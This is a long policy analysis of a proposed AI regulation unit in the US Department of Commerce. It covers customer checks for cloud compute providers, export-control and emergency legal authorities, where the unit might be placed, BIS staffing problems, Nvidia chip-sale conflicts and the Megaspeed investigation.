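# A dedicated AI regulation unit in the US Department of Commerce: mandate, coordination and staffing

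## What the proposed unit is and which rules it would run

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a new unit for AI regulatory policy in the US Department of Commerce. The unit would "co-design, implement, administer, update, and enforce" a scheme requiring companies that rent out the computing power behind the largest AI models to find out who their customers are, much as banks do. It would draw on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce bureau that controls exports with both civilian and military uses; the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards agency; and FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that enforces rules against money laundering. The Defense Department would tell the unit what national security requires, and the State Department would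 help bring other countries into the scheme.

That is nearly everything the two researchers wrote about the unit as an organization. The three sentences give no headcount, budget or place on Commerce's organization chart. The scope is also a little unclear, because "AI regulatory policy" could cover almost anything, while all five verbs refer to a single scheme of customer checks. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which Egan co-wrote, later called for a broader "centralized authority" in Commerce to manage AI risk and deal with both AI developers and the companies that supply them. Both proposals center on rules for who may buy, rent or remotely use large amounts of AI computing power, and on what conditions.

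### Why computing power

Compute is the usual short name for the computing power and hardware that train and run AI models. A hall of Nvidia chips is compute, and so is an hour's rented use of them. Researchers count its use in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. The total FLOP of a training run is every operation the chips perform from start to finish:

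$$\text{total FLOP} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed per chip} \times \text{share of peak achieved} \times \text{seconds}$$

The case for regulating compute begins with the enormous number of operations needed to train the largest models. Heim and colleagues estimated that a run of $10^{26}$ operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% of peak speed. That figure looks high. At the H100's nominal speed of about $9.9 \times 10^{14}$ sixteen-bit operations a second, the formula gives about 38,000 chips. Either way, a developer needs tens of thousands of advanced chips in one place or closely linked, and few companies can supply them. Egan and Heim listed Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Oracle as examples of the firms their scheme would cover.

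They also expected few customers to be affected. Their suggested starting threshold was the compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of 2023, and they cited an estimate of $50 million for training GPT-4. A customer spending that much negotiates with a sales team, often well in advance because chips are scarce, so the supplier knows about the order before the work starts. They predicted a wide gap between ordinary customers, who would never come near the threshold, and frontier developers, who would pass it from the outset. But by their own account, training requirements were doubling every six to twelve months. A threshold fixed in 2023 would therefore cover more developers every year, which is one reason "update" is among the five verbs.

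Cloud companies can easily measure use because they bill by the chip-hour, so they already know how many chips a customer had, of what type and for how long. Putting those numbers into the formula, with an assumed share of peak speed, gives an estimate of total FLOP without anyone looking at the customer's code or data. Billing records don't show whether the chips were used to train a new model or serve an existing one to the public. Heim and colleagues thought that providers could probably tell the two apart from technical traces such as network traffic, though changes in algorithms and hardware would keep altering those traces.

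The argument that most shaped the proposal is that mistakes are easier to correct with rented compute than with exported chips. Once a chip has left the country, the US government cannot call it back or control what its owner does with it, and a buyer can pool many small purchases into one large cluster. A supplier can shut off rented compute at any moment. Egan and Heim therefore opposed a July 2023 bill that aimed to stop users in China and Macau from reaching controlled chips through the cloud. They argued that under a blanket ban, American firms would lose market share while China built its own capacity or found access elsewhere. They preferred to keep the customers, monitor how much compute they used and cut off the dangerous ones.

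This is a good argument, but it has limits. Shutting off a customer stops the next training run but doesn't affect a model the customer has already trained and copied elsewhere. It also applies only when supplier and customer are separate firms. A company that trains models in its own data centers has no outside supplier to check it, and where the two are close partners, Heim and colleagues saw unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. Egan and Heim left room to include in-house compute later, which they thought would probably need new legal authority. They also conceded that some small, specialized models, which their scheme would miss, already raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons. The scheme also did not cover the compute used to run models after training.

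### The rules the unit would run

A compute provider, such as Amazon Web Services, gives customers access to computing power, usually through the cloud. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to establish who a customer is, who owns it and whether it poses a risk. Before renting out 40,000 chips, for example, a provider would ask the customer for proof of incorporation and the names of its owners, then check these against government registries.

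Under the proposal, the government would set a threshold in total FLOP. Each provider would track its customers' use and complete the checks before any of them crossed that threshold. It would also keep records and report to the government any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile, such as one with strong ties to a country of concern. The government could then order the provider to pause or end service to a customer that broke the rules, and could penalize a provider that deliberately failed to comply.

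Export controls would supply a second set of rules. An export license is the government's permission to send a controlled item to a particular recipient for a particular use. Since 19 November 2026, for example, a company that ships advanced chips to a data center in Norway has needed one if it knows that the center will give Chinese-headquartered firms more than a set amount of compute. The Entity List is BIS's list of foreign parties that may receive controlled US goods only under license. BIS added Huawei in 2019, so an American supplier needs a license to sell it controlled chips. Egan and Heim wanted to extend this requirement to rented compute, so that a provider would need a license to supply anyone on the list with compute above the threshold. They deliberately went no further because the checks would first show how Chinese customers used American compute, and the government could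 then tighten the rules.

The most ambitious use of the checks, tentative even in 2023, would be to enforce the safety and security practices that leading AI companies had promised the White House they would follow. If the government made those promises binding, a provider could refuse large amounts of compute to any developer that broke them. The unit would then be enforcing domestic AI safety rules, a much bigger job than verifying names and owners.

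The Biden administration soon tried part of this. Executive Order 14110, also of October 2023, directed Commerce to make compute providers report foreign customers who trained models using more than $10^{26}$ operations, and Commerce proposed rules for this in 2024. Heim and colleagues pointed out that providers still had no duty to check American developers, and that no explicit authority required them to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might later do harm. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

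### Who does parts of the work now

The five verbs overlap, and the proposal does not define each one. In practice, co-designing means writing the rules with industry and outside researchers. Implementing means turning those rules into duties, forms and guidance, and administering means handling the reports and cases that come in. Updating mostly means revising the threshold and the risk profiles. Enforcing covers investigations, orders and penalties.

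Readers who look up the existing offices will find the term "SI", which means AI in Commerce's recent documents. In September 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Morales, 2026, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*). Some experts find the phrase more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*).

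Five offices matter most, each working under laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

- BIS writes, licenses and enforces export controls. Its Export Administration division reviews license applications, keeps the lists of restricted parties, advises companies on compliance and revises the regulations, according to the profile in Future of Life Institute's *Export Administration (EA)*. For exports, then, BIS already does some of all five tasks. A recent instance of updating is BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a final rule of January 2026.
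- NIST does research, runs tests and develops guidelines and standards, the work described in NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that the agency revised in September 2026. It could help to co-design and update the technical parts of the rules, such as how to count FLOP. It does not regulate, so it has no part in enforcing them.
- CAISSI is Commerce's AI testing center at NIST, founded as the AI Safety Institute. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and tests models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, as set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its results could inform the design of a threshold and later changes to it. Its duties also include resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which would sit awkwardly beside a campaign to have those governments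 adopt customer checks.
- OICTS, the BIS Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services, polices foreign-adversary technology in American supply chains. It administers and enforces rules of its own, but they concern what Americans buy from abroad. The proposed unit would look mainly at who uses American compute.
- FinCEN receives banks' reports on their customers and enforces the rules against money laundering. It does all five tasks for customer checks in finance and none of them for compute. Egan and Heim described it as regulator, investigator and financial intelligence unit in one, and it is the closest thing to a working model of what they had in mind.

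### Whether the unit exists

As of early December 2026, no office appears to hold the full mandate. BIS comes nearest, and it moved closer in November, when it announced an interim final rule, meaning one that takes effect before the public has commented on it, to stop customers from getting around chip controls by renting access in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know that the chips will go into a data center providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), whether in a single data center or across linked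 ones. TPP is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers.

An H100 scores about 15,800 on that scale, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 of them. At 34% of peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than twelve years to perform $10^{26}$ operations. The November rule therefore applies at a far smaller scale than a threshold aimed at frontier training runs, but to far fewer kinds of customer. For example, it does not cover an American start-up renting 40,000 chips in Virginia, which is exactly the sort of customer the proposed unit would want a record of.

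The rule also works through the hardware, since its license requirement applies to whoever moves the chips. It imposes no general duty to identify large customers. Data center operators may start checking their customers anyway, because those that want more chips now have good reason to find out where their tenants' parent companies are headquartered. Morrison Foerster advised operators and cloud companies to reassess their customer due diligence promptly. Such checks would still fall short of a scheme in which providers verify identities to a common standard and report to an office that reviews the reports.

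When BIS announced this rule, the closest yet to the proposal, it said that two other bodies had drafted the text and directed its release: Treasury and the National Security Council, which is the president's forum for security policy. So the Commerce bureau that issued the rule and will handle the licenses did not draft it, although the proposal called for one unit to both design and administer rules.

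BIS has also updated these rules unevenly. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which revised the controls on advanced chips and added a new one on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework, but it formally removed most of the text only in the November 2026 rule. For the eighteen months in between, Morrison Foerster noted, companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

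The National AI Center, a Commerce office whose name could cause confusion with the proposed unit, opened in San Francisco in March 2026. The department set it up as a gateway for American AI companies that want government help selling abroad (International Trade Administration, *National AI Center*). *National AI Center to Connect AI Firms With Federal Buyers* (Smith, 2026) reports that by July it had a second assignment, connecting those companies with federal agencies that might buy from them. Commerce's chief technology officer, Moksh Jawa, said that the center could act as an "evaluative front end" for products that agencies might use, and that he wanted to develop this role with the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing. Neither assignment involves customer checks, licenses or penalties.

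## What the unit may do: its tasks and legal powers

Setting up an office inside Commerce gives it no power over anyone outside the government. To demand a cloud company's records, or to stop the company from serving a customer, officials need a law that allows it, and usually a presidential order or a regulation that applies the law to the case. No single law now covers everything the proposed unit would do, so it would have to rely on several. The law it uses would largely determine which customers it could get information about.

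### The power each task needs

Advising on policy is legally the easiest of the unit's tasks, because any Commerce official can write a memo to the Secretary. Advising isn't among the five verbs in the proposal, but Egan and Heim also wanted the unit to learn enough about regulating AI to inform wider policy. Getting the facts for that advice is harder, because the laws that let Commerce collect company information also restrict who may see it. A unit that gathered reports under one law couldn't assume it was free to use them under another.

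To design rules, the unit would need the power to make regulations. Without it, the unit could only publish voluntary guidance. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the source of most export-control powers, grants this power on unusually permissive terms. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), cites the act as authority for issuing final rules without first asking for comments. Updating rules takes the same power, so BIS can suspend a rule as quickly as it can issue one. The 2026 document, for example, suspends until 10 January 2027 a rule extending the restrictions on listed foreign firms to their affiliates. BIS issued that rule in September 2025 and first suspended it about six weeks later.

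To administer the rules, the unit would need the power to demand records and the power to refuse access. Under a license requirement, a deal cannot go ahead until Commerce approves it, so inaction blocks the deal. Under the proposed scheme for customer checks, a provider that had finished its checks could serve the customer unless the government objected. The unit would therefore need the power to issue a stop order, and would have to use it in time. A decision that took four months would come after a 90-day training run had finished.

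Enforcement requires powers to inspect, compel documents and impose fines. BIS has all of these for exports. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, describes special agents with law-enforcement authority, checks on foreign recipients before and after shipment, and criminal and administrative penalties. The unit couldn't send those agents into any cloud company it chose, because their authority covers only violations of the laws they already enforce.

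### Export controls and the cloud gap

ECRA authorizes Commerce to regulate exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country of items under US jurisdiction. It also lets the department list foreign parties and end uses that require a license. US jurisdiction covers many chips made abroad with American technology, so an Nvidia processor made in Taiwan remains subject to US rules in a Malaysian data center. But nearly all of these powers apply only when an item crosses a border, or changes user or purpose inside another country.

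Renting compute need not involve any of that. A customer in Shenzhen can send its code and data to a data center, wait three months and download the finished model without the chips ever moving. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity in this way was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which contain its export controls. It reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. BIS also took the view that letting a foreigner use a program on an American server was not an export, provided that the user couldn't download it or receive controlled code or technology.

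As a result, until November a Chinese company could rent advanced chips from a data center without a license, even outside China, although it needed one to buy them. According to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026), BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that subsidiaries of Chinese-headquartered companies need a license for these chips wherever they operate.

The November 2026 rule closed part of this gap. According to Wiley's note, it materially narrows the old position but does not completely reverse it. BIS still licenses the chips rather than declaring remote computing an export, but a data center that already has them now needs its own license if it starts selling large amounts of compute to Chinese-headquartered customers. The drafting is loose about geography. The summary of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*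 (2026) refers to "overseas data centers", while the background section covers data centers "wherever located". The wider phrase probably adds nothing inside the United States, because a chip that stays in Virginia has not been sent abroad or transferred within a foreign country.

The rule is most open to legal challenge where it covers chips delivered before it was issued. If renting out capacity was never subject to the EAR, a court might ask why taking on a new tenant now counts as a transfer of the hardware. Morrison Foerster called some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable". Data centers that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a license "or face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for an operator that needs more American chips, but much weaker if it already has all it wants.

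One part of ECRA does reach services directly. It lets BIS control the support that Americans give to certain weapons programs and to foreign military, security or intelligence services, even when no item moves. Under the regulations, an American cloud company would need a license to rent chips to a customer that it knew was training a model for Chinese military intelligence. A provider with no duty to ask about its customers will rarely know this. Customer checks would therefore help the government use a power it already has, which seems to be one of the better arguments for them.

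The Bureau of Industry and Security can also require customer checks as a condition of an export license. In January 2026 it agreed to consider licenses for exporting chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. One condition is that the buyer screens its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. Such conditions bind only companies that want a license.

The Remote Access Security Act would settle the question by adding foreigners' remote access to the activities that ECRA covers. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but it had apparently not become law by early December. Its best chance that year was the annual defense bill. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish news summary, lists the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act as the three chip-export measures in the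 negotiated text, but not the remote-access bill.

### Emergency powers and the 2024 proposal

Once a President has declared an emergency over a foreign threat, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 allows the government to investigate, regulate or block transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The act can apply even if nothing leaves the country, such as when a foreign customer rents a chip in Virginia.

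President Trump applied it to cloud computing on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. Executive Order 13984 told Commerce to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers, because hackers abroad were using rented American servers to hide. Commerce did not publish a proposed rule until January 2024, and by then President Biden's AI order had given the rule a second purpose.

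The 2024 proposal would have required each provider to run an identification program and make its foreign resellers do the same. Providers would record a foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, contact details and internet addresses. They would also report to Commerce when a foreign customer trained a large model that might assist malicious cyber activity. The Secretary could forbid or restrict accounts for particular foreign persons or countries, a power that closely resembles one FinCEN holds over foreign banks.

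This is the closest the government has come to writing down the scheme Egan and Heim wanted, but it was broader and cruder. The identity checks had no compute threshold, so they would have covered a foreigner renting one small server to host a website. Providers would have had to ask all their customers to learn which were foreign. The emergency behind the 2021 order concerns malicious cyber activity, so it is a strained basis for rules about biological weapons or military planning.

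Commerce had not finished the rule when Biden left office. Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, removing the instruction behind the reports on training runs, but he left his own 2021 order in place. No final rule appears to have followed. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar seemed to assume there was none when they introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026. The bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Gottheimer said the companies needed "legal clarity" to do so.

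The supply-chain order behind OICTS, signed in 2019, rests on the same emergency law. It lets Commerce block or set conditions on deals in information technology from suppliers controlled by foreign adversaries. In January 2025 BIS used it to prohibit certain sales and imports of internet-connected vehicles with Chinese or Russian components, one of the cases that GAO describes. The order would matter to the unit if a Chinese cloud company offered compute to Americans, or if an American data center ran on Chinese equipment, but it has little bearing on Chinese customers of American companies.

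### Reports from American developers

Export controls and emergency powers give the government little authority over an American company that trains a model in the United States. To reach such companies, the Biden administration turned to the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilizing industry. The act lets the government demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony where it needs them to carry out the law. Commerce has long used this power to survey industries that matter to defense.

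Under the 2023 order, developers of the most powerful models had to report their training runs, how they protected the finished models and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. In September 2024 BIS proposed making the reports quarterly, but the order was revoked before that rule was final.

Critics thought a mobilization law was a poor fit for the routine oversight of commercial software. Defenders reply that the act defines national defense broadly and that a survey is a mild use of it. Even on the most generous reading, this power only lets the government collect information. A company that had reported an alarming test result could have continued training the next day. The act also lets a President allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. An assertive President might try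 to ration compute that way, but a lawsuit would surely follow. Most of the act's powers lapse unless Congress keeps renewing them.

### Three customers

Suppose a company headquartered in China wants to rent 5,000 H100 chips in either Malaysia or Virginia. The chips have a combined total processing performance of about 79 million, more than six times the limit in the November rule. Suppose also that an American company is training its own model on its own chips.

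| Authority | Chinese firm renting in Malaysia | Chinese firm renting in Virginia | US firm training its own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECRA, as BIS now applies it | License for whoever supplies or repurposes the chips | No license, unless the provider knows of a prohibited military or weapons use | No control on training |
| 2021 cloud order, if Commerce finished the identity rule | Checks if the provider is American or resells an American service | Checks, and the Secretary could bar the account | Nothing |
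| 2019 supply-chain order | Nothing | Only if the firm also supplies technology to Americans | Only for foreign-adversary technology in its systems |
| Defense Production Act, if a President revived the reports | Nothing from a Malaysian provider | Reports from the American provider on its cluster | Reports and inspection of records |
| Remote Access Security Act, if enacted | License for the remote access | License for the remote access | Nothing |

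The US government now has two chances to intervene in Malaysia. Advanced chips sent there need a license whoever the tenants are, with an exemption for American companies that file reports. A Chinese-headquartered tenant of this size also triggers the separate data-center requirement. But if the firm rented 700 chips, it would stay under the limit. A start-up with Chinese founders and investors would fall outside the license test if it was truly headquartered in Singapore and had no Chinese parent, even though BIS expects suppliers to look into Chinese ownership and control. The rule also doesn't cover chips that China makes without American technology.

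If the firm moves its order to Virginia, most of this no longer applies. American law is then stricter about a data center near Kuala Lumpur than about one in Virginia. Under the 2009 interpretation, even adding the firm to the Entity List would not by itself stop the rental, which is why Egan and Heim wanted to extend the list to compute. Finalizing the customer-identification half of the 2024 proposal would give the unit the customer's name and payment details, and give the Secretary a way to close the account, but it would not tell the unit how large the training run is.

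These laws give the unit almost no power over the American company. ECRA could apply if the company sent the finished model abroad, but the November rule deleted the Biden-era control on model weights, as Morrison Foerster notes. None of these laws now requires the company to tell Commerce about the training run, and the Remote Access Security Act wouldn't change that, since it concerns foreign users. This is a serious problem for the more ambitious version of the unit if it is meant to address powerful models that might be dangerous whoever builds them, because the unit has the least power over the developers most likely to build one.

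### What the Secretary, the President and Congress can each provide

The Secretary of Commerce could create the unit by internal order, using existing powers. A 1950 reorganization plan gave the Secretary most of the department's powers, with permission to delegate them. The internal order could bring staff together and give the unit day-to-day use of the department's licensing, supply-chain and survey powers. The Secretary could also finish the identity-check rule, because the 2021 order still calls for one. However, Commerce's spending laws have long required the department to notify the appropriations committees before it reorganizes its offices, and the Secretary can spend only what Congress provides. OICTS developed in this way, with BIS choosing where to put it and Congress funding it. The next Secretary could close the unit by issuing another internal order.

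A President could do three things that a Secretary cannot: declare a new emergency specific to AI, which would fit better than the current one on cyberattacks; issue a new order for reports under the Defense Production Act; and command other departments, which Commerce can only ask for help. Export licensing already depends on this authority over departments, since a 1995 executive order still governs how Commerce, Defense, Energy and State review applications and settle disputes. These presidential measures need not last any longer than a Secretary's order, and Biden's AI order lasted less than fifteen months.

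Only Congress could require an American developer to get permission or pass a safety test before a large training run. Only Congress could give the unit money that lasts beyond the annual budget, or write the office into law so that no Secretary could abolish it. Even then, the office could be left with almost no staff.

Export controls do have support in Congress. In December 2026 Senator Jim Banks urged colleagues to pass the chip measures in the defense bill, after what he called the most bipartisan hearing he had ever taken part in, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). He wanted to keep the best chips from China, which does not imply support for licensing American developers.

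### A workable written mandate

An order from the Secretary could be the unit's first mandate, and a later bill could reuse most of its text. The order would need to settle at least the following.

1. Which customers the unit covers, and where. An honest first version would name foreign customers of American cloud companies, along with foreign data centers that use controlled chips. It would leave out American developers until Congress acted. Claiming them without a law would invite a lawsuit over the first order the unit issued.
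2. The law behind each duty, and the official who may use it. License decisions would rest on ECRA and identity checks on the 2021 order, with the delegation written out for both. "The unit shall oversee AI compute" is not enough.
3. Who drafts the rules. BIS did not write the November rule itself, and Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before. A Secretary can't stop the White House from dictating a text, but could require the unit to attach its own written analysis to any rule it must run.
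4. How a stop order works. The mandate should say what evidence the unit needs, how many days it has, how long the order lasts and where the customer can appeal. For most foreign customers in the United States this clause would have no force until Commerce finished the rule under the 2021 order.
5. Who may see the information, including in Congress. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026), a release from the committee's Democrats, announced that Senator Elizabeth Warren was using a statutory power to demand information on the enforcement of AI chip controls. Regular reports to the committees of both parties would make such demands less necessary.
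6. What happens when a President revokes an order or BIS stops enforcing a rule. To avoid a repeat of the confusion over the 2025 diffusion framework, the mandate could require the unit to publish, within a fixed number of days, a list of the duties that have ended and those that continue, and to say what providers should do with the customer records they already hold.

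## Where to place the unit and how to protect its decisions

Egan and Heim left open where in Commerce the unit would sit. It could go inside BIS, NIST or an office directly under the Secretary. Congress could instead create an independent agency, or a President could run the work from the White House. The choice affects which laws the unit can use on its first day, how much AI companies will trust it with technical details, and who can stop it from acting.

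### Five places for the unit

| Placement | Legal powers | Technical trust | Access to secrets | Speed | Distance from pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Export controls, supply-chain powers, special agents | Good on chips, thinner on AI models | Cleared staff, who depend on other agencies for intelligence | Quick to issue rules, slow to grant licenses | Two political appointees above it |
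| NIST | Almost none over companies | High | Some, through CAISSI's security tests | Slow, because standards need agreement | Scientific culture, same Secretary |
| Office under the Secretary | Whatever the Secretary delegates | Depends on who joins | As good as the Secretary's | Fast when the Secretary cares | Very little |
| Independent agency | Whatever Congress writes | Could become high over time | Needs agreements with intelligence agencies | Years to set up, then formal votes | The most, though less than it once was |
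| White House | None of its own, but can direct departments | Small staff that changes with each President | The best | The fastest | None from politics, some from Commerce's trade work |

BIS is the strongest candidate because it already has the powers. The Secretary has delegated most day-to-day use of ECRA to the bureau, so an office elsewhere in Commerce would need fresh delegations and would still have to borrow BIS's agents and license files. BIS has also taken in a new regulator before, OICTS, which in 2024 barred the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. However, the bureau is probably short of people who have trained large models. An engineer who can classify a chip from its data sheet may not know whether a data center tenant with 40,000 of those chips is training a new model or running an existing one.

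NIST has more people with the relevant expertise, and developers let CAISI test their models under voluntary agreements. They might share less with an agency that could fine them. Congress can give NIST compulsory powers, as it did in 2002 when it allowed NIST teams to subpoena evidence after a building collapse. Those teams explain the failure and recommend changes to building codes, but leave punishment to others. NIST could do much the same for AI by supplying measurements to a regulator in another office.

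Congress could spend years creating an independent AI agency, and a President could still override its decisions or dismiss its members. The members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent agency, vote on licenses to export reactors and nuclear fuel. In 1980 they voted unanimously against sending enriched uranium to India's Tarapur power station. President Carter overrode them by executive order, as the law allowed, and an attempt in the Senate to block the shipment failed by two votes. Commissioners have less protection now. In 2025 President Trump dismissed members of several independent commissions without alleging misconduct, and the Supreme Court let some of the dismissals stand while the lawsuits continued.

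The White House can act quickly and has access to the best intelligence, but its staff can't amend the export regulations themselves. BIS had to issue the November remote-access rule even though it did not write it. National Security Council staff also rarely testify to Congress, and the Freedom of Information Act does not cover their records. Some of the technical work may move to the White House wherever the unit is placed, since CAISI has recently moved in that direction.

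### The case for funding BIS instead

The best argument against a new unit is that BIS is already short of people and the unit would compete with it for the same few specialists. Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall*, summarizing Bloomberg's reporting, says that the bureau lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff and that approvals for AI chips took months. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports that the same bottlenecks threatened President Trump's goal of boosting chip sales, and that officials and analysts thought any new control framework would depend on restoring the bureau's capacity. A new unit would also add another reviewer to decisions that already pass between Commerce, State, Defense and Energy.

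Companies would object to having a second regulator. An American cloud company with a data center in Malaysia may already need one BIS license for its chips and another for its large Chinese-headquartered tenants. Under the proposal, it would also answer to the unit for its customer checks. If the unit cleared a tenant and BIS then refused the chips meant for that tenant, the company would face conflicting decisions from the same department.

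However, extra money for BIS might never reach the customer checks. Every chip license applicant presses for an answer, and the supplier loses sales during the wait, but nobody lobbies the government to read a report about a customer. A bureau under pressure will staff licensing first, so the people who do the checks need their own budget line, wherever they are placed.

Money is only part of the trouble at BIS. Tom's Hardware notes that its head, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, insisted on examining nearly every license application personally. In an August 2025 Reuters report, republished by Marine Link, two sources called the bureau nearly paralyzed, and sources also described unissued rules and experts it had pushed out. Hiring more reviewers won't help much if one official has to review every file, and this is also an argument against the new unit if the same official would review its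 files.

On balance, the objections rule out a separate agency, at least for foreign customers, but not a separate office inside BIS. Such an office could use one customer file and one online portal for both licenses and checks, which would address most of industry's complaint. Its head would need written authority to clear routine cases without the Under Secretary's approval.

### An intelligence unit instead of a regulator

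Commerce might need better information more than it needs another regulator. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, took roughly this view after the 2024 election. SCSP's *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team* proposed a Techno-Economic Intelligence Unit to combine analysis from Commerce's bureaus and share data with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The unit would address a gap, because Commerce, unlike Treasury, has no office in the official intelligence community. Analysts from different agencies would work in joint teams, assess threats by common methods, and use commercial AI systems to help flag possible export violations and risky transfers in real time.

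The intelligence unit would have no power to write rules, refuse licenses or close accounts, which makes it easier to create and less alarming to industry. Commerce could sensibly have both units, because the intelligence unit would be most useful against undetected diversion, and reports from cloud companies would give its analysts data that the government doesn't now collect. SCSP dealt with enforcement separately, citing concerns that industry had undue influence over export decisions and suggesting rewards for whistleblowers, perhaps through a nonprofit-run program.

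But if the intelligence unit were set up instead of the regulator, it would depend on someone else to act on its findings. In the Megaspeed case, described below, Commerce had plenty of information but for a long time did not use it to restrict the company.

### Promoting chip sales and restricting them

The Commerce Secretary oversees both BIS and the International Trade Administration, whose National AI Center helps American AI companies sell abroad. Some balancing of export control and export promotion is compulsory, because ECRA requires the government to consider a control's effect on the American economy. Abby Warren, Trump's nominee to run BIS's licensing side, told senators in July 2026 that she would follow the statute. She said she would support controls where there were "significant national security concerns" while also considering their economic impact, according to IANS's *Trump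 nominee vows tougher AI export controls* (2026).

There is a serious case for selling less powerful chips to China. Caputo and Curi (2026) report in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Axios) that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, largely convinced Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that these sales would keep China dependent on American technology and stop it from developing alternatives. Egan and Heim made a similar argument for continuing to rent compute to Chinese customers.

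But the policy on Nvidia's H200, an older and still powerful chip, gave the government a direct financial interest in approving exports. Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the chip to China. Hours earlier, the Justice Department had announced a crackdown on a network smuggling the same chips, according to a letter to Lutnick published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on the two congressional tax committees, described how the sales work. Nvidia brings the chips from Taiwan to the United States for a security review. The government collects a 25% tariff when they arrive, Commerce grants an export license, and the chips go on to China. The tariff on $1 billion worth of chips would be $250 million, and the trade continues only while Commerce keeps granting licenses.

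Wyden and Neal called this an apparently unconstitutional tax on exports. They also accused Commerce of approving buyers with ties to the Chinese military, including firms with no physical presence at their listed addresses. Senators had already complained about the quality of the checks in March 2026, when the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren urged Lutnick to pause Nvidia's licenses for China and Southeast Asia. They said BIS could no longer rely on "assurances from executives who have a financial stake in the outcome", as Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Export Licenses Must Be Paused, Senators Tell Lutnick* (2026) reports.

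Congress dealt with a similar conflict in 1974, when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave the regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The equivalent here would be to take BIS out of Commerce. That would free export controls from the influence of a Secretary who also promotes exports, but not from that of a President who wants the sales. Trump made the H200 decision himself. A smaller reform would bar the unit's head from having sales targets or taking part in trade missions, and require trade officials to put any contact about a pending case in writing.

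### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based data center company and former Nvidia customer. A joint statement of 16 November 2026 from the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) gives the government's account of the early investigation. Commerce noticed suspicious activity and opened a case in 2024. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its own "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

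The people involved disagree about Nvidia's part in what followed. Two House Democrats, citing *The New York Times*, wrote that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had contacted BIS investigators in August 2025 and indicated that Kessler had authorized him to do so. A Commerce official said Kessler had not explicitly authorized the contact beforehand and, after learning of it, had told the investigators to continue "strictly by the book". Teter testified that he did not believe he had encouraged Commerce to put Megaspeed on the Entity List or discouraged it from doing so. *Howard Lutnick’s Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026, *Newsweek*) includes all three accounts.

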